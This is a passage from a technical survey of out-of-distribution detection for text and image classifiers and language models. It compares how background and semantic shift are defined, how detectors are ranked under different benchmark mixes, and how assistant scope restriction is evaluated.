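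A benchmark that averages over several pairs of datasets has a similar problem, because the proportion of each kind of shift can determine which detector comes first. Chen and colleagues don't calculate how large this effect is, but their averages make it easy to do. Let $w$ be the share of background pairs in a benchmark. Pre-trained Mahalanobis distance has the lower average FPR95 when

$$29.90\,w+70.68\,(1-w)\;<\;80.95\,w+33.89\,(1-w),$$

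which is true when $w$ is above about 42%. The table assumes that every pair of a given kind matches Chen and colleagues' average for that kind.

| Background pairs in the benchmark | Pre-trained, average FPR95 | Fine-tuned, average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| 3 of 8 | 55.4% | 51.5% |
| 4 of 8 | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| 12 of 14 | 35.7% | 74.2% |

Chen and colleagues used four background pairs and four semantic ones, and with that mix the pre-trained embeddings have the better overall average. Replacing one typical background pair with a typical semantic pair would have reversed the ranking. The last row has the same mix of background and semantic pairs as Arora and colleagues' fourteen pairs.

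The 42% figure depends on the metric, the text representation, the model and the background pairs. Replacing FPR95 with AUROC changes it to 40%. Averaging the token vectors of the first and last layers lowers it to 23%, while using the larger version of RoBERTa raises it to 67%. The figure is 35% with only the film-review pairs and 52% with only the toxicity pairs.

The ranking of classifier confidence (MSP) and perplexity also depends on the mix of shifts in the benchmark. Over Arora and colleagues' fourteen pairs, the average AUROC is 85.0% for perplexity and 69.7% for MSP. If twelve of the pairs had been semantic and two background, and each detector had kept its average for each kind, MSP would have led by 81.5% to 70.7%. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds separately, and they advise developers to choose a detector according to the shift they expect.

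By the same arithmetic, GNOME, Chen and colleagues' combination of the pre-trained and fine-tuned distances, has a lower average FPR95 than either distance alone whenever background pairs make up between about 5% and 83% of the total. This range is a better argument for GNOME than its lead in an evenly split benchmark, because a developer who has little idea of the mix would be fairly safe using it.

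Detecting a background shift counts as a success in all these averages, but a developer who wants a film-review classifier to handle book reviews would count it as a failure.

### Rejecting every shift

Duan and colleagues argue that background shifts are common and worth detecting. They give the example of a manufacturer that trains a sentiment classifier to learn what customers think of its products. Online reviews also discuss shipping and customer service, and including those comments could distort the company's decisions about its products.

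The manufacturer in the example has a good reason to filter the reviews, because it doesn't want to count complaints about delivery. But the classifier might still be correct to recognise "arrived two weeks late" as a complaint. The manufacturer therefore needs a label for "not about the product". With that label, the unwanted reviews would differ from the wanted ones in class as well as background.

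The BARLE method trains a classifier to keep background information that ordinary fine-tuning tends to discard. A small language model replaces some of the words in each training text to change the subject but not the sentiment. For example, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" becomes "a massive and perfectly executed painting". One term in the training loss then pushes the embeddings of the original texts away from those of the altered copies, and another pulls texts with the same label together.

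They compared BARLE with ordinary fine-tuning, using the larger RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance:

| ID → OOD | Ordinary fine-tuning, FPR95 | BARLE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions → news articles | 43.6% | 21.8% |
| Amazon reviews → IMDB | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| Amazon book reviews → Amazon DVD reviews | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 1.8% | 0.1% |

BARLE helped on every pair in the table, but still accepted most DVD reviews as book reviews. The last row is odd because Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning ruined detection on the same pair. One possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Duan and colleagues used a rate at most a tenth of the one Uppaal and colleagues used, so their models may have kept more of the original embeddings. Duan and colleagues did not test BARLE on new classes.

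The main argument for rejecting inputs with any kind of shift is caution, which Chen and colleagues recommend where mistakes have serious consequences. Arora and colleagues likewise think abstaining can be more important than adapting the classifier in fields like healthcare. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on all OOD text is more conservative than trying to answer as many inputs as possible with high accuracy.

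Arora and colleagues cite a classifier of toxic comments that worked less well for some groups than others. When comments were grouped by the demographic identities they mention, its accuracy on the worst-served group was 34.2% lower than average. They suggest that a detector could flag such comments so that the system treats them differently, but warn that someone could use the same tool to discriminate. Even if nobody intends to discriminate, a system that refuses unfamiliar ways of writing would refuse some people more often than others.

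### Rejecting new classes and accepting the rest

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the opposite view of background shift. They argue that a classifier should generalise beyond its training distribution, so a detector that rejects familiar classes in a new style works against the purpose of machine learning. A diagnostic system that refused every scan from another hospital, for example, would have limited use. In their tests, a detector has to accept familiar images and shifted images of the same classes, and reject only new classes. One benchmark trains on chest X-rays from a single source and counts X-rays from other hospitals as familiar.

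Their experiment with digits shows how much this choice can matter. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used notMNIST, a different collection with a similar background, as OOD. The conventional test counted only MNIST images as familiar, while the full-spectrum test also counted digits from two other collections, SVHN and USPS. The table gives AUROC for three established scores and for their own score, SEM. The energy score combines all the classifier's logits into one number.

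| Score | Only MNIST is familiar | Shifted digits are familiar too |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The energy score has the highest AUROC in the conventional test and the lowest in the full-spectrum test. Mahalanobis distance moves from last place to second. Both tests use the same OOD images and differ only in the definition of a familiar image. Shifted digits make up about 78% of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test, so its AUROCs mostly reflect how each method scores those digits.

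Yang and colleagues also tried a score based only on simple statistics from the network's first layer, which mainly capture an image's style. It reached 99.8% in the conventional test. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly on that test with very little information about which character an image contains.

SEM uses the same cancellation as the likelihood ratio that Ren and colleagues proposed for DNA. It divides an estimate of the probability of all an image's features by an estimate for its style features alone:

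$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)},$$

where $x_n$ stands for the style. This isolates the semantic part if style and content are independent. The method found style in the first layer of an image network, and text offers no equally convenient place to look.

Accepting every shifted input also means accepting the ones that the classifier gets wrong. An SNLI classifier has an accuracy of 67.5% on pairs from RTE, so it would mislabel almost a third of them, even though its labels still apply to every pair.

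### Rejecting what the classifier gets wrong

A third group of researchers would judge a detector by whether it rejects the classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define the right decision for an input $x$ with true label $y$ and predicted label $f(x)$ as

$$z(x)=\begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } f(x)=y,\\ \text{reject} & \text{if } f(x)\neq y.\end{cases}$$

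A meal-voucher request should always be rejected, because every label the flight assistant could give it is wrong. A book review or film review should be rejected only if the film-review classifier mislabels it. Averly and Chao point out that the other two policies are special cases of this one. Rejecting every background shift is right if the classifier fails on all shifted inputs, and accepting every one is right if it never fails on them.

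Real classifiers fall in between. Averly and Chao tested two image classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar styles. An ordinary network labelled 36.2% of the images correctly, and a more robust one, built on CLIP, labelled 60.6% correctly. They then used MSP to detect the images as OOD, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. MSP accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R images with the ordinary network and 92.3% with the robust one. A benchmark that rewards detecting every shift would therefore rank the more accurate classifier lower.

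MSP, which often performs worse than newer scores in conventional tests, was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, on both familiar and shifted images. No score was consistently best for new classes. Averly and Chao also found that the threshold affects the comparison. Developers usually set it to accept 95% of all familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Accepting 95% of only the correctly classified ones allows a higher threshold, which rejects more inputs from new classes. Every score they tested improved, and MSP improved most, matching the more advanced methods.

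They report that right and wrong answers on shifted images are easier to separate when the classifier is more accurate on them. This may be partly an artefact of their measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the detector accepts. A detector that accepted every answer would separate nothing, but its F1 would still rise from 53% at a classifier accuracy of 36.2% to 75% at 60.6%.

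Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should stop using OOD detection to evaluate safety monitors. One of their reasons is that OOD has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any brightness cutoff for calling the images OOD would be arbitrary, but researchers can still check whether each prediction is correct.

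They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. Even when the OOD images all belonged to new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the shift was a change in brightness, blur or resolution. Across 54 combinations of datasets and networks, the statistical ranking of six real detectors for OOD detection differed from their ranking for catching mistakes.

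Judging detectors by whether they catch the classifier's mistakes has drawbacks too. The right decision for an input can change whenever the developer updates the classifier, so two teams with different classifiers cannot share a list of inputs to reject. The classifier can also be right by luck. With two labels, a classifier that knows nothing about a new domain will still be right about half the time, and under this definition the detector should accept those correct guesses. Finally, some inputs have no clear right answer. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a badly corrupted picture of a dog still shows a dog, and the right label for a sarcastic or lukewarm review can be similarly unclear.

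### One thousand Yelp reviews

Averly and Chao, and Guérin and colleagues, experimented on images, but Arora and colleagues report enough figures to make a similar comparison for text. Their sentiment classifier, trained on SST-2's film-review extracts, labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, so it would mislabel 56 out of 1,000.

If a detector flags 95% of these reviews, at the same rate for right and wrong answers, it rejects about 897 right answers and 53 wrong ones. Whether that is good performance depends on what the detector is for.

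| Aim of the detector | Rejections that serve the aim | Rejections that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every shift | 950 | 0 |
| Reject only new classes | 0 | 950 |
| Reject the classifier's mistakes | 53 | 897 |

Assuming equal rates makes little difference at this threshold. Even if the detector rejected all 56 mistakes, it would also have to reject 894 right answers to reach a total of 950.

The case for rejection is stronger when the classifier copes less well. Arora and colleagues' SNLI classifier was right about 77.9% of the pairs in MNLI. A detector that flagged 95% of 1,000 such pairs would reject about 740 right answers and 210 wrong ones. In general, if a classifier's accuracy on the shifted texts is $a$, rejecting them without regard to correctness is worthwhile only when

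$$\frac{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}{\text{cost of a needless rejection}}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Rejecting the Yelp reviews makes sense if a wrong answer is more than about 17 times as bad as having to ask a person to check. For the MNLI pairs, the threshold is about 3.5 times. A company that wants a rough idea of customer opinion should probably let the Yelp reviews through. A hospital might reasonably reject both kinds of text, since a wrong answer there can easily exceed both thresholds.

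In Guérin and colleagues' thought experiment, applied to SST-2 and Yelp, a perfect OOD detector would slightly lower the system's accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 93.8% on SST-2, slightly lower than on Yelp. Given 1,000 texts from each source, the detector would reject all the Yelp reviews, 56 of which the classifier gets wrong, and accept all the SST-2 extracts, 62 of which it gets wrong. Accuracy on the accepted texts would be 93.8%, compared with 94.1% without a detector. With SNLI and MNLI, the same procedure would raise accuracy from 84.0% to 90.1%, but it would also reject half the inputs.

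If the goal is to reject inputs with any kind of shift, perplexity is clearly the better detector for the Yelp reviews. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of the reviews, perplexity wrongly flags 5.2% of SST-2 extracts, compared with 83.0% for MSP. But Arora and colleagues do not report how well either score separates the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, so we can't tell from their results which is better at catching mistakes. Averly and Chao's results on images suggest that MSP could be better.

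Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the classifier to the new domain as an alternative to detection. Adaptation usually requires some text from that domain, whereas a detector has to work without it.

### Are confidence and distance answering another question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the most popular scores are poorly suited to OOD detection, whatever the benchmark. A confidence score measures whether a classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, and embedding distance measures whether an input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues think no small change to the scores can fix this.

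A classifier can be unsure about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. A film review that balances praise and criticism may get a probability near 50% for each label, although such reviews are familiar. A meal-voucher request may get a high probability for "change booking", although such requests are new to the assistant.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with distance by training an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles do not separate cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. To test how much information such features contain, they also trained a simple classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images in advance. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from ImageNet,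 the large image collection used as ID data.

Li and colleagues found that where useful features did exist, irrelevant ones obscured them. Keeping only the features most relevant to a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one dataset could be bad for another. Features chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD, a 2024 collection that separates semantic shift from covariate shift more cleanly than earlier benchmarks, made one model worse at detecting images of textures and of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive therefore can't know which features to keep. Li and colleagues also note that MSP remains highly competitive with the many newer scores, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

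Their diagnosis is close to that of Guérin and colleagues, but the two papers draw different conclusions from it. Confidence is the wrong quantity for identifying the source of an input, but uncertainty about the label is much closer to the right one for catching mistakes. If the goal is to catch mistakes, flagging the balanced film review is sensible because the classifier may well get it wrong. The confident answer to the voucher request is a failure under either goal.

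For text, Arora and colleagues found a gap like the one Li and colleagues describe. In Arora's tests, a word-count oracle that had seen texts from both sources separated IMDB from Yelp perfectly, while MSP reached only 67.1%. The wording of the two sources clearly differed, but this had little effect on the sentiment classifier's confidence.

The argument about distance concerns models trained only on the familiar classes, so it applies less directly to pre-trained text embeddings. Distance can still be misleading with these embeddings, since an eccentric film review may be further from the training texts than an ordinary book review.

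Outlier exposure, one proposed remedy, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues count it among the remedies that do not fix the basic mismatch. It also requires the developer to decide in advance which differences should matter, because the developer chooses the outliers. If the outliers include familiar classes in new styles, the training discourages confident predictions on book reviews, where a developer would want them.

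Duan and colleagues tried a related approach on text, using English sentences from a translation dataset as the outliers. Training with these outliers raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 88.8% to 94.5% when a classifier of Yahoo questions received news articles. But when a classifier trained on SST-2 received Amazon reviews, the AUROC of a score based on cosine similarity fell from 98.2% to 90.9%. They measured the classifiers' accuracy on familiar texts, so their results don't show whether training with outliers makes a classifier worse at labelling unfamiliar reviews that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

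## Prompts that have no fixed set of labels

The definitions of semantic shift by features and by classes both depend on a list of labels, and a general language model has no useful list. Someone who types into a chatbot may want an explanation, a poem or a computer program, and many different replies would be acceptable. Tokens could be treated as labels, since the model chooses each one from a fixed list (Llama 2's has 32,000 entries). But every possible reply consists of those same tokens, so no prompt could require a new label, and no prompt would count as a semantic shift under the definition by classes. Under the definition by features, by contrast, very little would count as background, because almost any property of a prompt can affect the best reply. Even its style can matter, since a joking message may deserve an informal answer.

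The training distribution is also hard to define, because companies often do not disclose what their models were trained on, and a web-scale collection contains some text of nearly every kind. Zhang and colleagues argue that the meaning of "in-distribution" needs revisiting for such models. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by training a small model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. Misspelled stories were therefore unfamiliar to the model. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1, their measure of unusual internal activity separated clean from misspelled stories less well, probably because Llama had already seen many typos.

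### One tax question under five definitions

Suppose a hospital uses a language model as a medical assistant, and most patients write to it in formal English about symptoms and treatments. One patient asks, "Is the cost of a knee operation deductible from taxable income in the United States?" Another asks the same thing in slang, "can i write off my knee op in the us lol". These prompts have no fixed set of labels, so researchers have used several substitutes, which classify the change in topic and the change in style differently.

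| What replaces the label | Medical question → tax question | Formal wording → slang |
|---|---|---|
| The requested task, broadly defined ("answer a question") | Background | Background |
| The requested task, narrowly defined ("give tax advice") | Semantic | Background |
| The assistant's permitted scope | Semantic, if the scope excludes tax | Background |
| Whether the prompt has an answer | Background | Background |
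| Whether the model's answer will be good | Semantic if the answer becomes bad | Semantic if the answer becomes bad |

Under the fourth definition, information such as the country matters, because tax law differs from place to place and the question has no single answer without it. Under the last definition, the classification depends on the model. The slang is a semantic shift for a model that answers the formal question correctly but misinterprets "write off", and not for a better model that interprets the phrase correctly.

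Slang can also change the meaning of a familiar word. Discussing language models, Tamang and colleagues class unfamiliar vocabulary and style as covariate shift, but they class it as concept drift when a negative word becomes slang for something good. If "write off" had acquired a new meaning since the model's training, the same words would now need a different answer.

### The same task on different texts

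In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles. They then gave it articles from other publishers, which they called "near" OOD, and Reddit stories and conversations, which they called "far" OOD. If the task is treated as the label, all of these are background shifts, because the task was always to write a summary. Ren and colleagues did not separate background from semantic shift, and used "near" and "far" only to describe how much the documents resemble BBC news.

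Their main score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, applies the idea of the likelihood ratio to embeddings:

$$\text{RMD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

The first term measures a text's distance to the BBC texts, and the second measures its distance to web pages in general. A high score means the text is further from the BBC collection than its distance from ordinary web text would suggest. The score can be computed from the embedding of either the article or the summary. The table gives AUROC.

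| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of summary | Plain distance, article | Relative distance, article | Relative distance, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 95.8% |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Forum discussions | 80.0% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

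Subtracting the general distance helped most in detecting news from other publishers. The subtraction cancels what BBC articles share with other web text and keeps what is peculiar to the BBC, although a summariser's task is the same for any publisher. As with the film reviews earlier, a method meant to remove "background" in the sense of what texts have in common can make a detector more sensitive to background in the sense of features that don't change the task.

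Zhang and colleagues gave MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics, a mix of mathematical problems and general questions, which differ in both topic and task. Their likelihood ratio, computed on the question alone, had an AUROC of 21.4% when the general questions came from SQuAD and 13.0% when they came from BoolQ, so it usually ranked the general questions as more familiar than the mathematics.

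They therefore let MetaMath answer first and applied the ratio to the answer, which raised these figures to 63.8% and 61.4%. The answers could reveal that a question was unfamiliar. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave "30" as its final answer. Applying the ratio to the answer reached 90.8% and 88.8% with a model specialised in law. Another version, which scored the answer given the question, did better than the answer's ratio for MetaMath but fell as low as 0.5% for the law model. A developer would have trouble choosing between the two versions without examples of the unfamiliar questions.

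### A deployment's scope as the known classes

A developer who builds an assistant for one purpose can restore something like a label set by stating what the assistant may do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform whose assistant should explain only the software. Diagnostic advice could breach regulations or professional norms even if it were correct. By the same reasoning, the medical assistant should decline the tax question even if it could answer correctly.

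The scope can differ between two assistants that use the same model. *Fence* (2026), which describes filters for such assistants, leaves the definition of "off-topic" to each application. A scope also defines what is on-topic in much more detail than what is off-topic. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) notes that developers cannot feasibly list every off-topic prompt by hand, and proposes generating examples with a language model.

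Rodrigues and Vas showed that when a prompt supplies the labels, semantic shift depends on that list rather than on the training data. Their RoBERTa classifier, trained on one application's intents, labelled 96.8% of that application's requests correctly and none of a second application's, because it could not output the second set of labels. Claude, which received the relevant list in its instructions, reached about 94% on both without retraining. The second application's requests were therefore a semantic shift for RoBERTa but not for Claude, whose instructions included the new intents.

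In *OffTopicEval*, the models had to infer the boundary from a longer description. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants and tested them with 20 open-weight models. Each assistant received 50 English questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions outside it. Some of the results:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
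|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.5% | 25.5% |

These tests mix background shift with semantic shift. The off-topic questions were all multiple-choice, while the in-scope ones were ordinary questions, so a model could partly rely on the format to tell them apart. When Lei and colleagues reworded the off-topic questions to resemble in-scope ones without changing their content, most models refused far fewer of them.

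Lei and colleagues also translated the questions, which comes closer to isolating background shift because an in-scope question is still in scope in Hindi. Qwen-3 accepted 97.6% of the translated in-scope questions, almost as many as in English, but Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 73.1% to 49.0%. Mistral's stricter screening therefore also turned away legitimate users who wrote in another language.

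Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, separated the shifts more explicitly. Their "near" tests changed the class but kept the style, and their "far" tests changed both. No test changed only the background. Their detector breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. It then records which features tend to follow one another from layer to layer on in-scope texts, and flags texts with unusual transitions. They compared it with Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC.

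| Test | Kind of shift | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups against four other collections (average) | Both | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| AG News, one class in scope at a time (average) | Semantic | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| ROSTD | Semantic | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| SNIPS | Semantic | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| CLINC150 | Semantic | 73.9% | 86.6% |

The new method ranked first only on AG News, so the kind of shift alone does not explain the ranking. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute its failure on CLINC150 to the features, which are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow intents.

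They also looked at the out-of-scope articles that their detector rated as most familiar. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, these were mostly reports on technology companies' finances, such as a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. The knee-operation question is just as hard to place, since a hospital might well want its assistant to answer questions about medical costs.

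### Whether the prompt has an answer

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) puts language models in a simulated workplace, where colleagues ask questions that relate to the task but that the available information doesn't answer. The right response is to admit that the answer is missing, ask for clarification or stop. The benchmark's description also covers questions outside the assistant's role, so it combines two definitions that classify the tax question differently.

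Whether a question can be answered is a poor guide to whether it is unfamiliar. "How much of my operation can I deduct?" may closely resemble thousands of earlier questions but lack the facts needed to answer it. A strange question in an unusual style may still have a clear answer.

### Whether the answer will be good

Llama 2's training data is undisclosed, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, could not check what it contained. They instead counted a collection of problems as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it exceeded the original model's abilities. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MultiArith, a small set of arithmetic word problems. The "far" OOD problems came from fields like algebra and geometry, and the "near" OOD problems came from five other sets of word problems.

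Ordinary embeddings capture mathematical similarity poorly. In one example, the embedding of "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the embedding of a product of algebraic powers, but only 0.65 with the embedding of "8-0+9=?". The answers are no easier to distinguish, because very different problems can all end in a short number.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured how an answer's embedding changes on its way through the model. Write $f(y_l)$ for its squared Mahalanobis distance from the familiar answers at layer $l$. Their trajectory volatility score is the average change between neighbouring layers:

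$$S=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|f(y_l)-f(y_{l-1})\big|.$$

If the distances for one answer are 10, 12, 11 and 12, the score is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.3. If they are 10, 15, 9 and 12, it is (5 + 6 + 3)/3, or 4.7, although both answers end at the same distance. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Far problems | Near problems |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.7% | 60.1% |
| Perplexity | 85.6% | 59.4% |
| Distance of question | 75.9% | 60.3% |
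| Distance of answer | 74.9% | 44.5% |
| Trajectory volatility | 98.8% | 92.6% |

Wang and colleagues did not separate semantic from background shift. If the task is "solve a mathematical problem", all the shifts are background. If each field of mathematics is a class, the far problems are a semantic shift and the near ones mostly are not. The new score could tell the collections apart, but it was weak at predicting mistakes. Its rank correlation with whether an answer was correct was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the older scores did worse.

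Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in summarisation, where people rated summaries from four of the collections. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the ratings on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all four collections, the correlation was 0.415 when perplexity was combined with the relative distance, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. As they rejected more inputs using the combined score, they rejected Reddit stories and chats first. They rejected almost no articles from CNN and the Daily Mail until the rejection rate passed 30%, even though the relative distance had identified these articles as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 95.8%.

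The opposite happened in translation. None of their scores detected legal texts as unfamiliar to a model that translated English into French, and the relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 38.9%. But the model translated those texts well, so a developer who wanted good translations would not have wanted the detector to reject them.

Even a nearly pure background shift can make answers worse. Suresh and colleagues added typos to multiple-choice exam questions, leaving the numbers intact. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for the 2025 reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano. The correct options stayed the same, except perhaps in a few questions where a changed letter altered a technical term. This would therefore count as a background shift under most definitions, but a developer who judges prompts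 by the quality of the answer would want to catch the new mistakes.

Prompts from real users can differ in several ways at once. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided a million conversations with OpenAI's models by date, user group and place. They trained 81 smaller models on some of these subsets and tested them on others, in 192 combinations. Another language model compared their replies with those of models trained on data from the test subset. The replies of the models facing unfamiliar prompts were judged worse in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the user group changed. These percentages don't show how much worse the replies were.

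Seegmiller and Preum call this covariate shift, but they did not separate wording from topic or task, and new users may bring new tasks. The original replies also came from several OpenAI models. If the mix of models differed between groups, the expected answers changed along with the prompts, so the shift was not purely covariate.
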